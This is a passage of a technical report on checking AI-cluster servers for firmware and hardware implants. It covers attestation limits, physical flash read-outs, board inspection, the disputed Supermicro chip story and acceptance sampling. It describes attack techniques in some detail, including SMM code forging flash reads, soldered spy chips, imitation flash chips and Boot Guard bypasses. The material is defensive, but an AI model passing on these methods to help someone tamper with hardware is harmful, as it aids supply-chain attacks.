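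### When the maker is the problem

NVIDIA both signs the firmware and publishes the reference values, so an implant added before signing would match those values. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) states that the external roots of trust support only certificates that lead back to NVIDIA. DICE doesn't remove this dependence on the maker. The maker may know the device secret, and the value that the DICE code produces normally stays the same when the maker updates that code.

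Open designs are the main way to address doubts about the root of trust itself. NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, examined Caliptra's permanent code and firmware for Microsoft, and tested whether an attacker could bypass its loading checks or interfere with its measurements. CHIPS Alliance (2025) also reports audits of the circuits. Outsiders can repeat this work on Caliptra, but not on NVIDIA's designs.

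An audit of a published design doesn't prove that the chip in the server matches it, because the specification leaves turning the design into silicon to the manufacturer. Caliptra also doesn't examine what the measured firmware does. The owner's signature helps here, because the owner can hold back a release for review before signing it.

The random data that the owner adds protects against someone who stole the device secret before delivery and wants to impersonate the chip later. According to the specification, the first registration is vulnerable because the thief could register a false identity in place of the real one. That registration should therefore happen over a connection to the server with no other machine in between. The chip has room for only two 16-byte additions, so a second-hand buyer may find both already used.

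### Extracting keys with physical access

In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the encrypted memory of Intel and AMD servers. They placed an interposer between a DDR5 memory module and its socket and recorded the traffic. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so they could work out secrets by comparing the recordings. They recovered a key that Intel servers use for attestation and forged reports that passed as genuine. The equipment cost less than $1,000, and the attack also required root access on the host.

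The forged reports affect GPUs too, although the researchers didn't extract a key from a GPU. In confidential mode, the verifier accepts one report from the main processor and one from the GPU. If the processor's report is forged, a genuine GPU may be exchanging data with a virtual machine that the attacker can read.

Intel and AMD replied that these features are not promised to stop attacks with physical access to the memory connections. NVIDIA's threat model similarly excludes probing inside the chip package. The GPU's memory is harder to reach than a server's memory modules because it is in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues judge that opening the package would probably destroy the chip.

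For an owner who runs jobs directly on the hardware, TEE.fail changes little, because ordinary mode doesn't rely on those reports. It matters if the operator uses confidential mode to protect weights from technicians or anyone else who can open the server. Checking reports against a fixed list of machine identities would catch those signed with a key from another server, but not those signed with a key taken from a machine on the list. The operator then has to rely on locked racks, records of who opened them, and checks for anything sitting between a memory module and its socket.

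## Reading firmware directly from the flash chip

An attestation report is trustworthy only if the maker's keys and the root of trust that signs it are. To get evidence that doesn't depend on either, an operator can open the server, attach a separate reader to a flash chip and copy its contents. This works best for BMC and UEFI firmware, because outsiders can usually reach the chips that store it and get reference images to compare the contents with.

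### Why software on the server isn't enough

Free tools such as flashrom and CHIPSEC copy the UEFI flash from inside the running operating system. The request passes through the chipset, where an implant can interfere with it. On Intel machines, firmware can set the chipset to interrupt the main processors after every flash read. The processors then run UEFI code in system management mode, a privileged mode that the operating system can't observe.

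MITRE's *Copernicus2 SENTER the Dragon* (2014) describes a proof of concept in which code in System Management Mode detects each read and replaces the data before the tool collects it. According to HITB's *SENTER Sandman*, it could forge the results of flashrom, CHIPSEC and MITRE's own first reader. MITRE's researchers then built a second reader that uses an Intel security feature to turn off system management interrupts during the copy. This defeats that attack, but the reader still runs on the suspect machine.

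*Firmware Biopsy*, a talk by the Google engineer tweek on checking a large fleet of computers, describes the same weakness. It explains that software can collect images from thousands of machines, while reading at the chip's pins gives more trustworthy data from far fewer. The talk recommends reading each piece of firmware in at least two ways, so that an implant has to falsify every reading. In a cluster, it makes sense to run a software reader on every server and an outside reader on a sample.

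### Preparing the server

The steps below combine general practice with advice from Libreboot's *Read/write 25XX NOR flash via SPI protocol*. Libreboot makes open-source boot firmware, mostly for laptops, but its guide applies to any chip of the common 25XX NOR type.

1. Unplug every power cable and let the remaining charge drain. Otherwise the BMC will be using the chip that the operator is trying to read. On a new server, the best time is before anyone plugs it in, because the BMC may start writing logs as soon as it has power.
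2. Find the chips listed in the inventory, photograph them, and look up each part number. Many newer chips run on 1.8 volts instead of 3.3, and too high a voltage destroys the chip.
3. Copy each chip twice and compare the hashes of the two copies. If they differ, the connection is probably poor. Libreboot recommends wires no longer than 10 cm.
4. If the board splits one image across two chips, join the copies in the right order.
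5. Record the server's serial number, the chip's position and the hash, then compare the copy with a reference image on a separate machine.

Even when two copies match, the operator should check that they contain recognizable firmware. A chip reader with a loose data wire may return the same meaningless value for every byte on both reads.

Firmware copies need as much protection as the passwords in them. According to Moore, OpenBMC stores the decryption key next to the passwords, while Lenovo's XCC stores it in a separate security chip. Before sending a copy to an outside analyst, an operator should change every password the BMC held.

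### Clips, headers and chip removal

| Method | Time | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clip on the legs of a soldered chip | From about a minute to ten minutes per copy | Low at the right voltage, but other parts of the board may spoil the copy |
| Header that the maker left on the board | About the same | Lowest, if the board has one |
| Removing the chip with hot air | About a minute to lift it, but much longer to prepare the board and solder a chip back on | Permanent damage to the board or chip |
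| Recording the chip's traffic during start-up | One start of the server | Low, but the recording contains only what the processor reads |

The copying times come from hobbyists. *SPI flash* describes a purpose-built reader that copies a whole boot chip in a minute, and MatrixEditor's *Reading an SPI Flash Chip Using a Raspberry Pi* allows up to ten minutes for larger chips with a basic script. For reading the chip, Libreboot recommends a $5 circuit board and warns against the CH341A, a popular programmer whose 5-volt signals can damage the flash chip and the chipset.

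The main problem with a clip is that the power it supplies to the chip also reaches other components on many boards. Parts of the chipset may then turn on and send their own signals on the same wires. On some older laptops, Libreboot gets around this by connecting the machine's own power supply without switching the machine on. Doing the same on a server would start the BMC. If a clip gives inconsistent copies, the operator may have to remove the chip.

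SRLabs' *Hacking IOT devices using SPI flash* (2024) rates reading a removed chip as more reliable than reading it on the board. To remove the chip, a technician covers the surrounding board with heat-resistant tape and foil, then heats the chip with air at 330 to 340°C until the solder melts. Too much heat can loosen neighboring parts, and MatrixEditor's *adesto spi flash* suggests practicing on scrap hardware. On a server board, the technician can solder a socket in the chip's place, which makes later reads easy but also lets anyone else with access swap the chip easily.

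Some chips have no legs for a clip to grip. Spring-loaded probes fit certain packages, but Benoit, Heilles and Teuwen (2018), in *Attacking serial flash chip*, note that more complex packages cannot be read in place. Nozomi Networks' *Methods for Extracting Firmware from OT Devices for Vulnerability Research* describes a chip from a Verkada D40 device that had hidden contacts, no public datasheet and no support in flashrom. Even after removing the chip and soldering a wire to each contact, the researchers needed a dedicated chip programmer.

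If its parts follow the usual design, a B300 has about 32 flash chips that a chip reader might reach, including three on each BlueField card. At ten minutes a chip, reading them all would take more than five hours per server, not counting the time to take the server apart. For 1,000 servers, that would take one technician more than two and a half working years. Reading only the UEFI and BMC chips would take about eight weeks. The risk of damage also matters more on a GPU baseboard than on a motherboard, so it is hard to justify removing a chip there without a specific reason for suspicion.

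### Why healthy servers don't match

Hashes of the whole flash chip will almost certainly differ between two healthy servers of the same model, because the chip holds serial numbers, network addresses, settings and logs as well as code. A device with two firmware copies may also have a different release in each. tweek's team therefore split each image into parts and compared them separately.

| Part of the flash | Does it vary between healthy servers? | How to compare it |
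|---|---|---|
| Program code | No, for the same release | Hash each program and compare it with the reference image |
| Second firmware copy | Yes, if it holds another release | Compare it with the reference image for its own release |
| Settings | Yes | Decode them and review each difference |
| Serial numbers and network addresses | Yes | Check them against the labels and the inventory |
| Logs | Yes | Check that they contain only log entries |
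| Areas between the known parts | Usually not | Compare them with other servers, and examine any unexpected data |

On an Intel server, the UEFI chip starts with a descriptor, a small table that divides the flash into regions and sets read and write permissions for each. The UEFI region contains firmware volumes, which work like folders. Kovah (2014) shows in *Analyzing UEFI BIOSes From Attacker And Defender Viewpoints* that these volumes hold files, many of them programs in the same format as Windows executables. Analysts can therefore extract each program and hash it.

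CHIPSEC can list the programs in a known-good image and check another image against that list. Firmware Security's *chipsec gets new uefi whitelist command* (2017) relays the developers' example of DerStarke, an implant described in leaked CIA documents. The clean image had 276 programs, and the image with the implant had 279. This implant can also alter existing programs, which wouldn't change the count, but an altered program's hash would no longer match the list. The developers also used the tool to detect a UEFI implant by Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware.

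A list of programs doesn't cover pictures and other fixed data, which the operator also has to compare because of flaws like LogoFAIL. tweek warns that analysts need to take extra care with the areas between known regions, and that some areas will remain unanalyzed.

On a BMC that runs Linux, an analyst can unpack the system image and compare it file by file. The settings area matters most, because Moore's altered Supermicro settings file left the firmware itself unchanged. The settings area may look unreadable at first. Moore had to remove four layers of encoding from a settings backup for a Supermicro X10 board, using keys that were all in the firmware, to reach ordinary files, including the account list. An analyst can check such files for anything that runs at start-up.

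These comparisons produce false alarms, which tweek's team suppressed with rules written by hand for each maker and UEFI version. In a cluster of identical servers on the same firmware release, one set of rules may be enough. A genuine mismatch still needs investigation because, as Binarly (2021) points out, responders can't tell from the mismatch what caused it.

### Where reference images come from

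The best reference copy to compare with the chip's contents is usually the maker's update package for the exact release, downloaded on an internet-connected computer with its signature checked. The package rarely matches the chip byte for byte because it may be compressed or omit parts the factory wrote once. An analyst has to unpack it before comparing.

Moore's 2026 survey gives an idea of how often that is possible. Ordinary tools, with no secret keys, extracted a complete Linux file system from 168 of the 374 firmware payload files, and 33 of the 40 makers had at least one file that opened this way. These figures cover all the management equipment in the study, so they aren't a success rate for AI servers. They also count only files that yielded a readable file system, which some comparisons don't need.

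The images that didn't open fell into three groups:

- Simple devices, such as power equipment from APC and Eaton, don't run Linux, so there is no Linux file system to find. Analysts can still compare the raw code.
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise's iLO 4, 5 and 6 use one large signed program. Moore could read it, but only after rebuilding its memory layout.
- Huawei's older BMC firmware is encrypted with a key kept in a security chip on the server, and Moore found no way to open it offline.

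Vendors can also start encrypting firmware partway through a product's life, as Hewlett Packard Enterprise did with part of its iLO 5 updates in early 2020. Black Hat's *HPE iLO5 Firmware Security* (2021) lists the contents of one such release, where the encrypted image is about 16 MB and the main readable one is only about 2 MB. The researchers had to work out the encryption before continuing their analysis.

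An encrypted package can still serve as a reference if the device stores the image exactly as the maker shipped it, because an operator can compare the encrypted bytes without reading them. The comparison fails if the device decrypts the image before storing it or re-encrypts it with its own key. Buyers should ask the maker how the device stores the image, and request hashes of the fixed regions as they appear on the chip. Apple has done something close to this for its Intel computers. *EFICHECK(8)*, the manual for an Apple tool, describes comparing part of the firmware with known-good hashes.

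An operator who doesn't have the maker's image can compare servers with each other or with earlier copies from the same server. Neither comparison would reveal an implant present in the whole batch. An image called "golden" isn't necessarily independent either, since NVIDIA uses that name for the copy that a BlueField card's own BMC makes.

### What read-outs have found

iLOBleed is the clearest case of firmware analysis confirming an implant in a server, but it didn't involve a clip. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* explains that Hewlett Packard Enterprise gives owners no way to read iLO firmware, so Amnpardaz copied it by exploiting known flaws. The company published hashes of the infected and original versions. It also made a tool, described in Padvish's *What is iLO?*, that copies iLO firmware and checks it against a list of approved versions.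 A more careful implant could try to falsify such a copy, as MITRE's proof of concept did for UEFI.

Google's checks found oddities but no implants. tweek reports descriptors that gave the main processors full access to regions they shouldn't have been able to read. On some other machines, software could read a protected region even though the descriptor forbade it, while identical models with the same UEFI version didn't allow this. The cause was a chipset pin that overrides flash protection, which some makers connect to a jumper or to another controller on the board. The pin's state isn't stored in the flash, so an external reader would have missed it, and operators should therefore use both methods.

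Nobody appears to have published a case of a clip read-out finding an implant in an AI server. That is weak evidence that such implants don't exist, because few owners do these read-outs, and those with the most valuable clusters have little reason to publish the results.

### What a read-out misses

Many components store their firmware internally instead of on a separate flash chip, so a clip can't read it. In a B300, this is usually true of the roots of trust, programmable logic chips, power supplies and TPM, which make up 24 of the 81 components. The ten drives are another gap, because an SSD's main firmware is usually mixed in with the owner's data, in a layout that only the controller tracks.

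A read-out also doesn't cover code built permanently into a chip, which may have flaws, or the chip's fuse settings, which may have left debug access open. An implant that exists only in memory won't appear either, though unplugging the server will have removed it. Like attestation, a comparison misses malicious code that the maker shipped.

The hardest case is a flash chip replaced with an imitation. *SPI Spy*, an open-source device on GitHub, replaces a flash chip and supplies an image from its own memory. Developers use it to test firmware without waiting to rewrite a real chip, and it has worked on a Supermicro server board, the X11SSH-F. A malicious version could give a clean image to someone reading the chip and an altered one to the processor at startup. The current device is a circuit board that anyone opening the server would notice, so an attacker would need to make it much smaller.

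A related attack supplies genuine firmware for the signature check and different firmware afterwards. *Now You See It* (Hudson and Bosch, 2019) describes a way to change firmware after Intel's Boot Guard has checked it, even though Boot Guard is meant to resist physical attacks on the flash.

An operator can record the traffic between the chip and the processor during start-up and compare it with the reference image. Benoit and colleagues describe this technique, which uses probes on the chip's pins, as a way to reconstruct the memory a device is using. It would show the altered code on its way to the processor, unless the imitation chip detected the probes. Replacing the suspect chip is simpler. The operator buys a new one from an ordinary distributor, writes the reference image to it on a separate machine and solders it in. The operator also has to restore the server's serial number and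 network addresses, and entering them by hand is safer than copying the region that holds them from the old chip.

### Monitoring the flash continuously

A read-out shows the chip's contents only at the time it is taken. Roots of trust such as Titan and Cerberus protect the flash continuously, but a buyer can't normally add one to a finished server.

Flashkeeper is an open-hardware attempt to fill that gap. 3mdeb (2026) describes it as a flexible circuit board that fits permanently on top of a flash chip. The simplest version makes the chip's connections easier to reach, and another controls write protection. A more advanced version adds a small programmable chip that checks the flash image while the machine runs and accepts new firmware only from authenticated users. It doesn't depend on the computer maker's verification features.

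The project is aimed at PCs, and its documentation is less definite about some features. Flashkeeper's *Hardware Architecture* lists verification at start-up, while 3mdeb describes it at run time. A server operator would also need a version that can handle the larger flash chips BMCs often use. For now, the simplest version may be the most practical, because it lets a technician connect a reader without dismantling the server. That could save a lot of time if the operator plans to read the BMC and UEFI chips every year.

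*Peacock* (2026) monitors firmware behavior instead of stored bytes. It adds a component to UEFI that records which firmware services run during and after start-up, protects the record with the TPM, and sends it to a separate machine for checking. *Peacock* reports that, in tests on well-known UEFI bootkits, this helped detect altered service tables, Secure Boot bypasses and malware written to the drive. It could therefore detect an attack that never touches the flash. But the recorder runs inside the firmware it monitors, so an implant that starts earlier might avoid it. The server maker would also probably have to include the recorder in a signed release.

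Hardware that stays on the flash bus, such as Flashkeeper, occupies the same position as a malicious interposer, so an inspector could mistake one for the other. Operators who install Flashkeeper should photograph each device in place and record its serial number so that later inspections can distinguish it from hardware an attacker added.

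## Inspecting the board for added or altered parts

A small part soldered between a flash chip and its processor can change the firmware as the processor reads it, even though the copy on the chip is unmodified. Finding such a part requires examining the board.

### What a hardware implant can be

*SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of over fifty attacks on circuit boards, distinguishes tampering with the board from tampering with the silicon inside a chip. Someone who tampers with the board can add, remove or swap parts and wiring, but can influence a chip only through its inputs and outputs. Tampering with the silicon changes what the chip itself does.

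| Change | Example | Would a flash read-out or attestation notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chip on a bus | A part that alters the BMC's firmware as the BMC reads it | A read-out usually wouldn't. A signature check or measurement inside the processor would, if it covers the altered code |
| Extra chip on a debug or serial port | A part that types commands into an administrator's console | No, unless it goes on to change firmware or measured settings |
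| Swapped component | A recycled or counterfeit chip | Yes for a chip with its own certificate, no for power parts and simple logic |
| Part inside a connector or cable | A network socket that copies traffic | No |
| Altered silicon | Changed transistors in a chip with the right markings | No, because the chip can still hold genuine keys |

Good signature checks defeat much of the first row, regardless of the implant's location or size. Game consoles are a useful test because their owners have physical access and a strong incentive to add chips that run pirated games. Hobbyists repeatedly broke the original Xbox's security, partly because the console sent a secret key across the board unencrypted. Microsoft designed the later Xbox One to distrust every signal from outside its main chip, and Harrison and colleagues knew of no chip in 2024 that would let it run pirated games.

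### Bloomberg's report on Supermicro

Bloomberg's *The Big Hack* (2018), the best-known account of hardware implants in servers, remains unconfirmed. It reported that a Chinese army unit had tiny chips added to Supermicro motherboards at four subcontractors' factories, where middlemen had bribed or threatened the plant managers. According to the article, the chips were not much bigger than a grain of rice and looked like an ordinary signal component. They were connected to the BMC and made the server contact computers on the internet for more code.

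According to the article, testers in Ontario found the chips in 2015 on servers from Elemental, a video company that Amazon was about to buy. The article also says that Apple found them and that investigators eventually counted almost 30 affected companies. Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources, who confirmed various parts of the account.

The companies' denials were unusually specific. Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident, and was not under a gag order. It also said the Apple unit in the story had about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not 7,000. Apple guessed that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident, in which it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article*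 that it had commissioned only one outside security review of Elemental, and that the review identified no modified hardware. Supermicro said it knew of no investigation.

Officials mostly sided with the companies. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had "no reason to doubt" the denials, as CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reported. FBI director Christopher Wray told senators at a hearing to "be careful what you read", but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Rob Joyce of the NSA said government investigators had found nothing to support the story, according to CyberScoop.

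Bloomberg stood by its reporting and added a case that October. Security expert Yossi Appleboum gave it documents about manipulated Supermicro hardware at a US telecommunications company. Bloomberg didn't name the company because of a nondisclosure agreement, according to Data Center Knowledge's *NSA Cyber Official Asks for First-Hand Accounts of Chip Hacking*.

In December, Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had found no malicious hardware in a representative sample of its motherboards, including the type pictured in the article and boards bought by companies the article named. Reuters identified the firm as Nardello & Co., but Supermicro didn't release the report (Fortune, 2018).

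*The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), Bloomberg's follow-up, draws on more than 50 sources and describes the added chips as one of three alleged operations. According to the article, in 2010 the Pentagon found code hidden in the start-up firmware of thousands of Supermicro servers, in 2014 Intel traced a breach to an update from Supermicro's website, and in 2015 the FBI began warning companies about the chips. The 2014 claim is the best supported because Intel confirmed that it had dealt with a problem in "non-Intel software on two systems" that year, but that claim concerns an update, not a chip.

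This time some sources gave their names. Mukul Kumar, formerly of the chip designer Altera, described an FBI briefing. Mike Quinn, formerly of Cisco and Microsoft, said Air Force officials had described a chip blended into the wiring of a multilayered board. Mike Janke, an investor, said two security firms he advised had examined altered boards for the FBI. All three were passing on what others had told them. According to the article itself, no customer has said it found malicious chips. Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations", and the NSA said it could not confirm that the Pentagon incident had happened.

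Nobody has publicly shown one of these chips, or published an X-ray image or technical analysis of one. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, thought the attack plausible but the story wrong, because someone would already have photographed a chip if the tampering were widespread, and attackers have easier ways to add a backdoor. The named accounts from 2021 are some evidence that US officials believed chips had been added and warned companies about them. Classification could explain why no specimen is public, but thousands of suspect boards would have been in private hands, and any owner could have had one examined. The evidence is too weak to count the case as a known implant or to justify rejecting Supermicro servers because of it. Supermicro's failed signature checks are a better-documented reason for caution.

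### Demonstrations and interception

Whether or not the story is true, researchers have shown that the technique is feasible. Hudson's 2018 talk *Modchips of the State* presented a prototype implant on the connection between a BMC and its flash chip. The implant exploited a design error that let the BMC run its firmware without checking a signature. An attacker needs physical access to replace one small resistor with an active part, which then gives control of the BMC. Hudson's prototype was slightly larger than the resistor and used external wires, according to TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200*. A finished version would have to draw its power and timing from the data line alone. Harrison and colleagues call this tricky, though Hudson argued that a sophisticated attacker could do it.

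Monta Elkins of the security firm FoxGuard took a simpler approach in 2019. Computing's *Tiny $2 spy chip can be added to IT hardware* describes how Elkins used a $150 soldering tool and a $40 microscope to solder a chip from a $2 hobby board inside a Cisco firewall. The chip could use the serial port to change passwords and settings and let in a remote attacker, because the firewall trusted anything physically connected to that port. Many BMCs have a similar console. The firmware doesn't change until the chip acts, so a firmware check on delivery would find nothing.

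Spy agencies had such tools years earlier. The leaked NSA catalog that lists the IRATEMONK drive implant also lists an implant for a server's debug port, others inside USB plugs, and one in a network socket that copies and injects traffic. The USB and network implants could work with a radio, so they are a greater danger to an isolated cluster than a chip that needs the internet. According to *The Tao of Hardware*, the only malicious hardware most people had heard of before 2013 was the game console chip.

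The evidence for tampering during shipping is much stronger than the evidence for tampering at factories, because it includes the NSA's own 2010 account of diverting server shipments. A server altered in transit differs from others of its model that reached the buyer by another route, so comparing them can reveal the change. As with comparing firmware copies, this method fails if someone altered the whole production run.

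### Photographs, scales and X-rays

The cheapest inspection is to photograph both sides of the board and compare the pictures with those of a trusted board. Software aligns the images, extracts features such as part outlines and markings, and flags differences. *FPIC* (2022), which introduces a set of labeled board images for this work, notes that a difference may result from imaging conditions as well as from a change to the board.

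Photographs can mislead by showing harmless differences between boards or by missing electrical ones. For *PDNPulse* (2022), Zhu, Shan and colleagues bought seven new MSI computer motherboards, which came from two legitimate production lines. One power transistor had different markings depending on the line, so a strict comparison would have flagged genuine boards. They also bought 13 Arduino-type boards from one vendor, which turned out to be two batches that behaved differently electrically but could not be told apart by eye.

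Weighing a GPU tray is quick, but it can find only heavy additions. It might reveal a battery-powered tracker. A chip like the one Elkins used weighs a fraction of a gram, while the tray and its heat sinks weigh tens of kilograms, so ordinary variation in solder and thermal paste would hide the chip's weight. Checking the board against the maker's parts list is more useful, especially if the list shows which positions should be empty. Boards often have unused solder pads for optional parts, and those are convenient places to add an extra part.

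An X-ray image can show the wiring, the inside of components and parts hidden between the board's layers. It would be the obvious way to look for the chip Quinn described. But a single image shows all the layers on top of one another, so dense copper can hide a small part.

CT scanning takes X-ray images from many angles and reconstructs each layer of the board separately. If a detector 4,000 pixels wide has to cover a board half a meter across, each pixel covers about 0.125 mm, while a typical copper layer is about 0.035 mm thick. The operator therefore has to scan small areas one at a time, and may have to cut up the board to get the best images, so CT is suitable for checking a suspicious spot but not every server.

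Detection rates for these methods are of little use for planning. Harrison and colleagues found that in most studies, researchers test a method on their own examples, so nobody can compare the results or tell how well the method would detect a realistic implant. They also knew of no thorough study of how much genuine boards vary. An operator can learn little from a claim that an X-ray system finds implants without knowing the size of the implant and how many genuine boards the system wrongly flagged.

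### Measuring the power supply wiring

Electrical measurement has better published results than photography but needs more preparation. Almost every active part on a board connects to the board's power wiring, and an added part changes how that wiring responds to signals of different frequencies. With the board switched off, a technician touches probes to several points and sends in signals from a vector network analyzer. The instrument records how much of each signal comes back or passes through (the scattering parameters). Software converts these measurements into impedance, the wiring's opposition to current at each frequency.

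Zhu and colleagues measured several points and the paths between them, which gives n(n + 1)/2 curves for n points, or 15 curves for five points. They calculated how far each board's curves were from those of genuine boards. They suggest setting the alarm threshold at the average distance between genuine boards plus three standard deviations.

| Board | Sample | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
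| Arduino Due | 5 genuine, 5 altered | Three small malicious circuits | All found, no false alarms |
| PYNQ-Z1 | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | All found, no false alarms |
| PYNQ-Z2 | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | Errors with a single threshold |
| MSI motherboard | 4 from one line, 3 from another | A different power transistor | All separated |
| Intel network card | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | Cheaper parts | All found, no false alarms |

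These results are good, but the samples are very small. A method that misses 45% of altered boards would still catch all five about one time in 20. On the Arduino Due, accuracy with a single measuring point ranged from 62% to 91% depending on its location, while four points gave 100%.

A large buyer can learn the most from the PYNQ-Z2 failure. Two genuine boards with main chips made in different weeks differed more from each other than one of them did from an altered board. The researchers address this by measuring several trusted boards from each batch and matching a new board to the nearest group. On 39 Arduino-type boards, measuring four examples from each group at three points was enough to classify the rest correctly.

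An attacker can also avoid the power wiring by powering the implant from a data signal, as a finished version of Hudson's resistor would do. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurement could miss such an implant. It would have a good chance of finding Elkins's chip, an ATtiny85, because the team used that model in its own tests.

### Inspecting a GPU baseboard

A GPU baseboard is hard to inspect with any of these methods, and none of the boards in the impedance study resembles one. The largest board in the study had hundreds of parts, while a GPU baseboard has thousands.

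Heat sinks cover much of the top side, so a photograph misses whatever is beneath them. Removing eight large heat sinks from each server risks damage and takes far longer than taking the photograph. Their metal also absorbs X-rays. The underside and the motherboard's BMC area, flash chips, connectors and unused debug headers are easier to photograph, and they are also where the demonstrated implants would go.

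Manufacturers approve several suppliers for common parts so that a shortage doesn't stop production. One changed transistor was enough to split the MSI motherboards into two groups. A baseboard with ten parts that each have two approved suppliers could have up to 1,024 legitimate combinations. The actual number should be much lower because parts change by production batch. The operator still needs the manufacturer's records to know which combinations are genuine.

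Capacitors make the impedance method less reliable. Zhu and colleagues simulated an attacker who hides a chip next to the capacitors that steady the power supply. Single-point measurements were then at most 52% accurate, barely better than guessing, unless the probe was right beside the chip. Measuring between points on either side of the chip worked better, but doubling the number of capacitors reduced the accuracy again. A GPU baseboard has many capacitors because its chips draw a lot of current.

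False alarms would also add up. The MSI motherboard has more than 30 separate power sections. If each had its own three-standard-deviation threshold and the measurements followed a normal distribution, about 4% of genuine boards, or 40 in a cluster of 1,000 servers, would exceed at least one threshold. Someone would have to open each of those 40 servers and examine its board.

The lack of a trusted board is harder to solve. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) proposes using the board's design files to simulate its expected electrical response, and finds this feasible if the verifier knows the approximate electrical properties of the parts. NVIDIA owns the design files for its baseboards, so a buyer would have to negotiate for them or for NVIDIA's own measurements.

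A reasonable plan is to photograph the accessible areas of every server, sort the pictures into groups and ask the manufacturer to explain each group. The operator can then X-ray a few boards, some chosen at random and others because they look odd. Electrical measurement is better tried first on the simpler motherboards and network cards, where the operator has hundreds of identical examples, than on the GPU baseboard.

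### Altered silicon

Changing transistors inside a chip doesn't change its package, markings or weight. An ordinary X-ray shows the outline of the silicon and its connections, but neither it nor a CT scan at the scale of a board can resolve individual transistors. Firmware checks don't catch the change either, because the altered chip does the checking and can sign a report that looks genuine.

Electrical measurement is a partial exception. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) is based on the idea that a change in a chip's silicon should also affect the impedance of the board's power wiring. The PYNQ tests support this for chips with a different history. But if chips made about three months apart already give different measurements, normal variation would probably hide a change to a few hundred transistors among billions. Zhu and colleagues say their method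 is not meant to find altered silicon.

The reliable way to look for a change inside a chip is to remove the chip's layers one by one, photograph each with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the design. This destroys the chip, requires the manufacturer's design files, and does not show whether other chips from the same production line were altered.

Altering a chip is also expensive for attackers. Harrison and colleagues estimate that the features on a circuit board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those on a chip, so altering a chip takes much rarer equipment and far more reverse engineering. They consider it reasonable for most designers to ignore this threat, but not for designers of highly critical systems that a state might attack. Operators of such systems can't solve the problem by inspection, but they can avoid relying on one chip, for example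 by running the verifier on hardware from a different maker than the servers it checks.

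## Accepting, repairing and retiring hardware

The order of checks on a server matters almost as much as the choice of checks, because some interfere with others. For example, an operator who rewrites a flash chip before reading it erases any trace an implant left there and can never find out whether the server arrived clean.

### From the contract to the cluster

Some things are hard to get from a seller after the purchase, so they belong in the contract. NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends a clause under which any machine that fails the buyer's acceptance test counts as defective and is returned. It also recommends requiring a platform certificate, a signed list that ties a server's make, model and serial number to its components. The manufacturer creates the list at the factory, and a reseller who changes the components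 has to add a signed record of the change. The TPM is typically optional on servers, so the order has to include it.

The operator should also ask for firmware packages, hashes of the fixed regions on each chip, and a parts list that names the approved alternatives. Microsoft requires its hardware suppliers to review their firmware and run penetration tests on it. Most buyers can't require this, but they can ask whether a product has been through OCP SAFE, an Open Compute Project program in which approved outside firms evaluate a manufacturer's security and issue an endorsement that others can verify. The Open Compute Project warns that cloud providers can't rely on purchase agreements or attestation alone.

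Numbered seals on the crates are cheap and catch careless tampering. But NSA staff repackaged the servers they diverted, so an intact seal is weak evidence that a state hasn't tampered with a server. A list of device identities is harder to fake. In Microsoft's Project Odyssey, suppliers upload a signed list of the identities of their roots of trust, and Microsoft can check the hardware against it at each stage of assembly and again when the racks arrive. Other buyers can ask for a similar list, sent separately from the servers. A match shows that the root of trust is the one that left the factory, though someone could still have added a chip beside it.

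On arrival, the servers go into quarantine on a separate network, as the NSA also advises, so that a compromised machine can't reach the cluster. Before anyone connects the power, technicians photograph a random sample of the boards and read their flash chips.

Next, the operator rewrites the firmware of every server, using signature-checked copies that came directly from the maker. The operator starts with the BMC, using a method that doesn't run its old firmware, followed by UEFI and then the other components. Finally, the operator unplugs the server so that all the new firmware takes effect.

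Every server then has to pass attestation, and the operator records its device identities. The NSA's narrower test checks that secure boot is on, the TPM is active and the components match the platform certificate. This would reveal many swapped parts but not altered BMC firmware.

The remaining physical checks on the sample, such as X-rays of odd-looking boards, can run in parallel. The whole batch should stay in quarantine until the sample's results are in, because one confirmed implant changes how the operator should treat the other servers.

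### How many servers to open

Suppose there are N servers, K of them carry implants, and technicians inspect n servers chosen at random. If an inspection never misses, the chance of finding at least one implant is:

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the fraction is the chance that every chosen server is clean. With 1,000 servers and 10 implants, the first server chosen has a 990/1,000 chance of being clean, the second 989/999, and so on. Multiplying the fractions for all 100 chosen servers gives about 35%, so P is about 65%.

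Real inspections miss things. If an inspection finds an implant with probability d, a close approximation is:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − d × n/N)^K

| Servers with implants, out of 1,000 | Servers inspected | Chance of finding one, perfect inspection | Chance if inspection misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 65% | 40% |
| 10 | 258 | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | 517 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 950 | 95% | 48% |
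| 1 | 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

If ten servers are affected, an inspection that misses half the implants requires twice the sample of one that misses none. If only one server is affected, no sample size gives a 95% chance of finding the implant with that inspection.

The last column applies only if misses are random, as when a technician overlooks a part on some boards. A method can also miss a whole class of implants. Reading the flash chips of all 1,000 servers, for example, wouldn't reveal malicious code in the maker's own release. For roughly the effort of checking 258 servers with one method, the operator could check 129 with two. The chance of finding an implant that either method can detect would fall from 95% to about 75%, but the operator would gain some chance of finding implants that one method alone would always miss.

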